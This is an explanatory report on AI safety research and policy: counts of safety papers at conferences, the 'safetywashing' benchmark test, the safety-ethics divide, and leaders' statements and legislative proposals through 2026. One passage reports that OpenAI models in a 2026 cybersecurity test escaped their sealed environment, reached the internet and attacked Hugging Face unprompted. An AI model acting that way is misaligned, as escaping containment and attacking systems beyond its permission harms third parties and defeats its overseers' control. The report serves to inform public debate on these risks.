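Some of the jump may come from the way Silva defines safety. An attack on a language model counts as safety research, but a similar attack on a narrow image classifier counts as reliability research. A researcher who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots would therefore now count as working on safety, even if their aims hadn't changed. The rule is defensible, because a chatbot tricked into explaining how to make a weapon is more dangerous than a mislabelled photograph. About a quarter of the papers Silva counts as safety research are about attacks on language models or defences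 against them, so the rule probably doesn't explain most of the rise.

In 2025 safety also overtook ethics in Silva's count, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. That margin is small given the uncertainty about which papers pass the test of centrality, and it depends on where the line between safety and ethics is drawn. Silva puts research on protecting privacy under ethics, and the margin would be much wider without it. Silva also generally puts social bias in language models under ethics, but some of those papers could count as safety under a narrower view of ethics. Safety's lead is much clearer at the seven conferences on machine learning and natural language processing, which had 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

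### How the definition changes the answer

Silva deliberately chose a narrow definition because it resembles the one frontier companies use to decide which risks require action. One debatable choice is to count interpretability as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even when the researchers studied only a toy model and had no particular danger in mind. Interpretability and a small amount of work on monitoring made up 32.5% of safety papers in 2025. Without them, safety's share of conference papers that year would fall from 6.4% to about 4.3%.

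Roytburg and Miller used a wider definition that includes robustness, verification and explanation of AI systems in general. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those that contained at least one of 216 keywords on safety or ethics. Then they had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, remove papers that were mainly about something else. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords and 609 matched both safety and ethics keywords.

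Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand. The keywords found 91% of the safety papers but also flagged 41% of the unrelated ones, so they added the model. The safety papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords, so the keywords probably miss more in practice. Two people then checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report this as a kappa of 0.925, but that figure is 111 divided by 120, which is raw agreement without a correction for chance. The model's decisions matched one checker's in 109 cases and the other's in 113.

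*The state of global AI safety research*, published in April 2024 by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, covers research far beyond the conferences and puts safety at 2% of all AI research. It estimates that about 30,000 safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, and that yearly output roughly quadrupled. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024), safety's share between 2017 and 2021 was 5% for papers by American authors and 1% for papers from China.

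ETO used a trained model to find articles that "subject matter experts would consider highly relevant to the topic", in the words Semafor quotes. The results included clusters of work on gender bias, algorithmic fairness and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). ETO's parent centre has received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity that also funds AI safety and might welcome a finding that safety is neglected. However, the broad definition works against that finding by making safety's share larger.

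A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* added data for 2023 and found about 45,000 safety articles since 2018. The share was still about 2%, because AI research as a whole had grown quickly too. ETO warned that its model sometimes mislabels articles as safety research, so these numbers are estimates.

| Count | What it includes as safety | Papers covered | Safety share over the whole period |
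|---|---|---|---|
| Three-conference count | Narrow sense | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019 to 2026 | 4.2% |
| Silva | Narrow sense | Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 | 3.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Also robustness, verification and explanation | Twelve conferences, 2020 to 2025, without NeurIPS and ICML 2025 | 2.8%, or 3.4% with papers that also match ethics keywords |
| ETO | Also fairness, security and related concerns | AI research in any field with English titles and abstracts, 2018 to 2023 | About 2% |

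The broadest definition gives the smallest share mainly because ETO's data end before the jump of 2024. From 2019 to 2023 the share in the three-conference count was just under 1%, about half of ETO's figure for nearly the same years. ETO also compares safety with AI research of every kind, whereas the other counts cover only selected conferences. The 2% figure is therefore out of date for the leading conferences, though it may still be roughly right for AI research in general. ETO's current almanac lists 11,829 safety articles from American organisations between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, many times the number of safety papers in either conference count.

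Silva's study and Roytburg and Miller's found similar overall shares of safety papers, 2.8% and 3.1%, but they largely counted different papers. Silva found 4,317 papers that were in both the ten-conference collection and Roytburg and Miller's final set. Roytburg and Miller had classed 1,882 of these as safety. Silva's first screening put only 27% of those 1,882 under safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning, and most of the rest under ethics. The two classifications matched for 81% of the ethics papers.

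Counts of "responsible AI" papers are broader still. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, divides responsible AI into 14 dimensions, including safety, privacy, data stewardship, factual accuracy and environmental sustainability. One of its examples of responsible practice is a company that trains models when the electricity supply is cleaner. The number of responsible AI papers could therefore double without any new papers on keeping highly capable systems under control.

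## What do the safety papers study, and who writes them?

Most safety papers at the leading conferences study how models work inside (interpretability), how to make them misbehave (red-teaming), or how to train them to behave well (alignment training). Silva gave each of 2,182 safety papers one main subject, and these three made up 72% of them. Few papers directly study the catastrophes that people usually give as the reason for the field, such as AI systems that deceive their makers or help someone build a biological weapon.

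| Main subject | What researchers do | Silva, 2020 to 2025 | Three-conference count, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | 761 (34.9%) | 657 (28.2%) |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find out how it fails | 422 (19.3%) | 286 (12.3%) |
| Alignment training | Train a model to do what people intend | 398 (18.2%) | 457 (19.6%) |
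| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 127 (5.8%) | 298 (12.8%) |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other barriers around a model | 124 (5.7%) | 199 (8.5%) |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI systems whose work people struggle to check | 113 (5.2%) | 164 (7.0%) |
| Scheming and deception | Study whether models hide their aims or mislead people | 14 (0.6%) | 34 (1.5%) |
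| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack | 11 (0.5%) | 55 (2.4%) |
| Control | Limit the harm a model could do even if it worked against its makers | 2 (0.1%) | 9 (0.4%) |
| Biorisk | Study how AI could contribute to biological disasters | 1 (under 0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations, control and biorisk account for 28 (1.3%) of Silva's papers and 101 (4.3%) of those in the three-conference count. Timing explains part of the difference. Only the three-conference count includes 2026, which supplied 43% of its safety papers, and these subjects have grown from almost no papers a few years ago.

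Timing probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Silva's ten conferences include the three in the other count, so if papers had been labelled the same way in both counts, at least 73 of the 101 papers would have to date from 2026 or from 2019, when there were only nine safety papers in total. Silva's list of subjects also includes evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, with 91 papers, and auditing, with 13, which the other list lacks. In the three-conference count, some papers of these kinds may have been labelled as dangerous-capability evaluations because no other subject fit better.

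Both counts assign each paper a single main subject, which makes rare subjects look rarer. A study that searches a model's internals for signs of deception may count only as interpretability, and one that tricks a model into describing a pathogen may count only as red-teaming. Silva also left out the tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many tests of dangerous capabilities probably appear. Silva's claim that catastrophic risks are "almost absent" from the field's peer-reviewed output is too strong, because researchers pursue alignment training and scalable oversight partly to prevent such disasters. Even by the higher count, though, only about one safety paper in 23 is mainly about one of these four subjects.

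The mix of subjects has changed as language models have spread. In Silva's count, interpretability and monitoring fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking, constraining and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, however, so the number on agent foundations rose slightly, from six to about eight. The three-conference count differs for the early years, with adversarial robustness the largest subject until interpretability overtook it in 2023. There were so few papers a year then that a few borderline labels could explain the difference.

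### What the papers use as evidence

Most of Silva's safety papers (93.8%) rely on automated metrics, which are scores that a program calculates, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. About 38% analyse a model's internals and 21% design attacks. Only 1.1% (about 24 papers) study people, 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% audit a system. Ethics papers use each of these three kinds of evidence six to twelve times as often, but only 10.5% of them study people.

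Researchers have good reasons to use automated metrics. These metrics are cheap, anyone can rerun them, and some of the dangers have not yet occurred in any deployed system. But they are less suited to studying how people and AI systems work together. Even if all 24 or so studies of people were about scalable oversight, only about a fifth of the 113 papers on that subject would include one.

The evidence labels are based on titles and abstracts, so they miss any study of people described only in a paper's main text. Two models placed 85% of papers in the same subject group, but Silva published no agreement figures for the evidence labels. Even so, labeling errors are unlikely to account for the whole gap between 94% and 1%.

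### The safetywashing test

Much of the evidence consists of scores, so it matters what the scores measure. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether a higher score on a safety benchmark, a standard test researchers use to compare models, shows that a model is safer or only that it is more capable. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. They published the study in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track.

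The test has four steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Standardise the scores on each benchmark by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that every benchmark has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Find the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's value on it is its capability score. For the chat models, this one number captured 70.8% of the variation across all 12 benchmarks.
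4. Rank the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score means safer. Then calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1, or 100%, means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

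Five invented models show how this works:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.5 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.5 | 45 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 10 | −1.0 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 1.0 | 60 | 80 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 75 | 50 |

Knowledge and mathematics scores each have a standard deviation of 14.1. Model E is 20 points above the mean on both, so its standardised scores are both 1.41. With two positively correlated benchmarks, the first principal component weights both equally, at 0.71, so E's capability score is 0.71 × (1.41 + 1.41) = 2.0.

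The models, from least to most capable, are A, C, B, D, E. Their order on truthfulness is A, B, C, D, E. Only B and C differ, by one rank each, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. On resistance to attack, the ranks of models A to E differ from their capability ranks by 3, 0, 1, 1 and 3, so Σd² is 20 and ρ is 0. A company that replaced D with E could announce that truthfulness had risen from 60 to 75, even if it had only trained a more capable model. Resistance to attack would have fallen from 80 to 50.

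Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark that reaches this level is therefore about as close to capability as one capability test is to another. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
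|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in oversight experiments) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
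| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability, so they improved as models became more capable. Some other scores got worse, because more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models. Root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score tracks accuracy more closely because it is the sum of the calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. The score can still be useful for comparing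 two calibration methods on the same model.

### What the test can and cannot show

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A test that gave out marks at random would have a correlation near zero. Safety training could also contribute to a high correlation if the companies with the most capable models spend the most on it, and a correlation across models cannot separate its effect from that of capability. Ren and colleagues left out areas without well-established benchmarks, including transparency, so their results have little bearing on interpretability, the largest subject at the conferences.

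*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented the work to a wider audience on the online forum LessWrong. A reader called nostalgebraist objected that the paper's diagram of the method used the term "slope", which the methods section never defined. The objection has some merit. Readers need to know how to calculate both slope and correlation, because Ren and colleagues write that a benchmark where both are high lends itself to safetywashing.

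Two studies from 2026 support the general worry. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks for the same safety property often correlated only weakly with one another, so a company may look better or worse depending on which one it reports. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had similarly found a 76.8% correlation between one part of BBQ and capability. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

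Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied tests for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they are unsafe. Models' scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when Wang and colleagues averaged success on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they used the safe records alone. The test's official metric is also flawed, because a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers.

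Their work also shows that small samples can mislead. In a comparison of seven models, those that did better on R-Judge's safe records seemed to do worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The 26 chat models in the 2024 study are a better basis than seven, though some belong to the same family. Neither newer study recalculated the 2024 study's correlations for today's models, so the exact percentages describe models from 2024 and earlier.

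Ren and colleagues also suggest why people mislabel capability research as safety research. A well-known safety team may have written it, a company may want good publicity, or the authors may hope to appeal to a funder of safety research. Knowing who wrote and funded a paper therefore helps readers judge whether it is safety research.

### Authors and funders

Most of the growth in safety papers has come from researchers with no recorded tie to the dedicated safety field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the three-conference count had a recorded tie to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers whose full text the compilers could retrieve had such a tie. The number of papers without one rose from four to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the total increase.

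The compilers searched each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then had a language model check every match. The search misses groups not on the list and acknowledgments deep in an appendix, so 16% is a lower bound. It also can't show why people wrote the papers. Many of the other authors probably already worked on language models and took up red-teaming or interpretability as an interesting technical problem.

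MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, led the most papers, with 48. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led 46 and Google DeepMind 42, although the compilers say they credited Mila more leniently than companies. The order changes if one counts every paper with at least one author from an organisation. Google DeepMind then has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51, so company researchers evidently often join papers that somebody else leads.

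Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers, far more than any other charitable funder. The Long-Term Future Fund is next with ten, followed by the Future of Life Institute with eight. But 120 papers are only about 5% of the safety papers at these conferences, so Open Philanthropy's money does not explain most of them.

### The divide between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were within one field, either safety or ethics, but the gap between the two groups is probably narrower than this suggests. They built a network of 4,564 researchers with at least two papers each and linked those who had written together. The 83.1% seems to leave out anyone who had worked in both fields, since the separate figures of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics combine to exactly 83.1% if one counts just the links among researchers who had worked in only one field.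 Researchers who had worked in both make up 51% of the network. A single paper with keywords from both fields was enough to put someone in this group, so many of them may have only a slight connection to the other field.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of researchers lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics, and they conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random across the same network, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network. A better sign of separation is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

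Silva and Oduro make a more serious criticism, that AI safety leaves out harm to people, above all to Black people. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he stood for all of humanity. In their view, whoever defines AI safety decides whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. They point out that most companies' frontier safety frameworks have thresholds for biological weapons or loss of control but none for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

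By their count, only 11.3% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in at least one sentence, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none names Black communities.

Some of these results follow from the definitions. Silva's model did not count a paper as concerning harm to people just because it mentioned catastrophic risk, so a paper on preventing a disaster that could kill millions might not qualify. Social bias in language models mostly counted as ethics, so few papers about race could count as safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem and add measures that depend less on the labels. Of 254 papers about race, only three use safety vocabulary to describe the harm, and 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers. Research on Black communities is also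 uncommon within AI ethics, where 77 papers, or 1.8%, name them.

The criticism is most convincing when the harm comes from safety measures themselves. Several papers found that toxicity filters, or training meant to make models harmless, disadvantage speakers of African American English. The papers present this as ethics research, but a filter that treats one group's ordinary speech as toxic is a faulty safeguard under any definition of safety. As a practical remedy, Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared benchmark on which a model must both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly.

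Defenders of the narrow definition can reply that it picks out a distinct danger. A model that hides its aims or helps someone make a pathogen threatens everyone, and a test for discrimination would not detect such a model. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2023 that he considered the replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. That the danger is distinct is a good reason to have specialists in it, but which problem deserves more attention also depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much research could reduce the risk.

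Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh prefer the broad definition for other reasons. They worry that linking AI safety so closely to extinction puts off researchers with different concerns, misleads the public about the field, and makes people who doubt predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general. They see work on robust classifiers and the safe control of machines as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine. They add that existential risk is still an important research subject.

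A drawback of the broad definition is that it includes some robustness research that is especially open to safetywashing. Ren and colleagues found that performance on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for image classifiers, had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy. Silva put general reliability research in a separate category partly for this reason. The objection does not apply to all robustness research, because resistance to deliberately optimised attacks on images had a correlation of −41.8%.

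Much safety research appears outside conferences, for example on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, so the small number of conference papers on catastrophic risk does not mean that few people study it. Researchers may also keep some work on biological weapons private because the details could help an attacker. But work that never goes through a conference's main track does not get the anonymous reviews done there, so outsiders have less help judging its quality.

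## What have researchers and company leaders said in public since 2015?

In 2015, researchers and company leaders asked for more research on AI safety. By the end of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits on how fast or how far anyone may develop AI. The requests grew stronger over that period, but not steadily. The best-known call for a pause came two months before a weaker statement that only asked people to treat the risk as a priority.

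### Five open letters

The Future of Life Institute organised four of the five best-known joint statements from before 2026. The Center for AI Safety published the fifth, a single sentence on the risk of extinction from AI, in May 2023.

| Date | Request | Signatories include | Event behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" | Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun | A conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico |
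| January 2017 | Developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" (one of the 23 Asilomar principles) | Hawking, Musk, Hassabis, LeCun, Ilya Sutskever | A conference at Asilomar, California |
| March 2023 | AI companies should "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Musk, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Gary Marcus, Steve Wozniak | OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March |
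| May 2023 | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Hassabis | Rapid progress in chatbots, and Hinton's departure from Google to speak freely about the risks |
| October 2025 | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Wozniak, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry | Several companies had made superintelligence their stated goal |

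The 2015 letter was easy to sign because it did not call for any work to stop. The accompanying research agenda covered subjects from liability for self-driving cars to the control of highly capable systems, so an engineer could support it without believing that AI might cause human extinction. LeCun, who signed the letter as head of AI research at Facebook, later became a prominent critic of warnings about extinction.

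At Asilomar in 2017, participants voted on draft principles, and the organisers kept only those that at least 90% supported. Under one principle, developers must apply strict safety measures to AI systems designed to improve themselves. The signatories did not specify what the measures were, who would check them or what would follow a breach, so the principles were aims rather than pledges. Almost ten years later, Amodei proposed a law on self-improving AI systems.

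The pause letter was the first of the five to ask companies to stop doing something. It was also the most specific, because its signatories specified what to stop, for how long, and that outsiders must be able to verify the pause. If companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter.

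Some researchers in AI ethics also objected to the pause letter. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter focused on imaginary future systems and neglected the harm companies were already causing. They called for regulation requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems.

The extinction statement of May 2023 compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war but does not say what should be done. People who disagreed about remedies could therefore sign it, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did. None of the three signed the pause letter or the call for a ban on superintelligence, but they were not against all regulation. Two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman told a US Senate committee that he favoured a government agency to license the most capable models,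 and Amodei argued for regulation before the Senate that July.

### Amodei's essays of January and June 2026

Amodei's essays are the most detailed record of how one company head's requests have changed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage that "will test who we are as a species". He also warned against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that disaster is inevitable and quasi-religious thinking about the risks. In his view, some of the least sensible people had been the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and had called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

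Amodei published that essay on 26 January, a few days after speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, he had already described most of the dangers in it, including biological weapons, loss of control, mass unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. This time the language was sometimes starker and the timescales shorter. Amodei expected AI to be as capable as any human within two years, and to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Kahn found Amodei's proposed remedies more newsworthy, especially a progressive tax that could apply to the profits of AI companies.

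The dates in such essays may be unreliable. Kahn recalls that early in 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. By January 2026 that was largely true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses AI was writing between 20% and 40% of the code.

In June, Amodei asked for binding law, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he explained why he had not done so earlier. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take, so a law written then might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic had instead supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Legislators could then use that information to write narrower and better rules.

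He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he said had exposed serious risks to cybersecurity. He wrote that biological risks might soon follow, and that AI systems acting on their own might be a danger not long after. He wanted regulation to follow the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. If frontier models failed to meet high standards, he wrote, "their release should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety".

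The proposal covered models trained with computing power above a set amount. An outside body would test each model for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only on those grounds, and the law would need protections against political favouritism. Amodei thought that tougher rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but he did not want to ask for them yet. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), published on 10 June, adds that Anthropic also proposed wage insurance and other help for people whose jobs AI disrupts.

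### The summer of 2026

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wanted the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They argued that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Each company and country is also under pressure not to slow down alone.

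The 1,386 people who signed supported preparing to slow down, but did not necessarily want to slow down now. The request was mild enough to attract very senior people, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Signatories' personal comments varied widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted countries and companies to coordinate to slow it. Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the problem was real but warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

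The incident that company heads have cited most since also happened that month. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped from their sealed environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Riemer and Peter (2026) point out in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that Altman gave a cheerful interview only days after OpenAI disclosed this. On 25 July he said that humanity was "in the singularity", a term for runaway technological change, and called it "hugely positive". Riemer and Peter, two academics at the University of Sydney, think he was wrong.

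Seven weeks later Altman publicly agreed that AI companies needed to slow down. He was replying to Amodei, who wrote on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

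The incident did little damage, but Amodei argued that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he did not think other companies could dismiss this one as OpenAI's failure.

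Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) lists his departure among the events that intensified the debate, although it was not one of the two reasons Amodei gave.

Amodei's plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that outsiders can check whether it follows its safety practices.
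2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

He distinguished this from a halt to training. He also explained why he supported slowing down in 2026 after rejecting it in 2023. The models of 2023, he said, could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from them during a pause. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He said the models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so an extra year or two could be very useful.

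That argument is reasonable for alignment research but weaker for law and international agreements. Amodei himself complained in June that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. Governments could have used extra time after 2023 to set up testing bodies and work out how to verify an agreement with China, even if researchers could have learned little about deception from the models of that time. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools of this kind more than three years after the pause letter.

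### How other leaders replied

Altman wrote on the day the essay appeared that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Amodei wanted the government to first waive competition law so that companies could coordinate, but Altman wrote the next day that companies need not wait for a waiver or legislation to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

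Musk's full reply was "Dario is right". He had signed the pause letter in 2023, so his support for slowing down was less of a change than Altman's, though by then he ran a competing company. The Indian Express also reports that Hassabis agreed that a slower pace was needed. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, backed independent auditors and wanted to make the proposals "more than just talk", but added that a handful of companies must not end up controlling the technology.

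Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less convinced. According to the Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat, he implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. David Sacks, a technology investor, questioned Amodei's motives. Among the leaders who agreed with Amodei, Altman made a specific promise, but Musk's statement that "Dario is right" included no commitment that anyone could check.

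On 23 September Altman and Amodei took their concerns to the UN Security Council, according to the Associated Press.

### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Amodei published principles for legislation. A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and would take control in January. This made a federal law on AI more likely, though President Trump could still veto it.

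Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He now wanted a law with five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe in detail:

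1. Risk assessment. A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test frontier models, and government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators. All frontier companies would have to admit them.
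4. A speed limit on self-improvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to help develop later frontier models, except for safety work.
5. Pacing. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

The testing rule goes further than Amodei's June proposal, which would have let government block only the release of a model. A company can now face danger from a model it has not released, as OpenAI did in July, so a rule that covered only released products would apply too late. Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he did not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits over harm.

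The speed limit is the most novel of the five. Amodei distinguishes between using AI to help with research, which companies already do, and full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people. The waiting period would give people time to examine a model before it helped to make the next one. If each model helped to build a much more capable one and training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The real number would be lower because training takes time and a regulator could extend the wait, but the rule would still allow very fast progress.

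Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, made a similar objection. According to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, he thought that the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. The exemption for safety work is another weakness. Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. A company could therefore easily describe work that makes its next model more capable as safety work, and a regulator would need a way to tell the two apart.

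Amodei would have a qualified agency set the capability levels in his fifth principle, which avoids writing into law numbers that may soon be out of date. But a strict threshold and a lax one would have almost opposite effects, and because he proposes no values, his support for the principle does not show which he would accept.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it were perfectly aligned. They therefore proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which society could relax as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for the first threshold would mainly be whether people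 could still monitor what the model was doing.

This was a considerable change of emphasis for OpenAI. In its earlier post, *AI progress and recommendations*, the company wanted "minimal additional regulatory burdens" for AI about as capable as the systems of that time, though it already treated superintelligence as a separate problem. Altman acknowledged that limits did not naturally excite him.

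To measure capability, he and Brockman suggested perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words, or pieces of words, in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one before seeing it. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, while a better model that gives each a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

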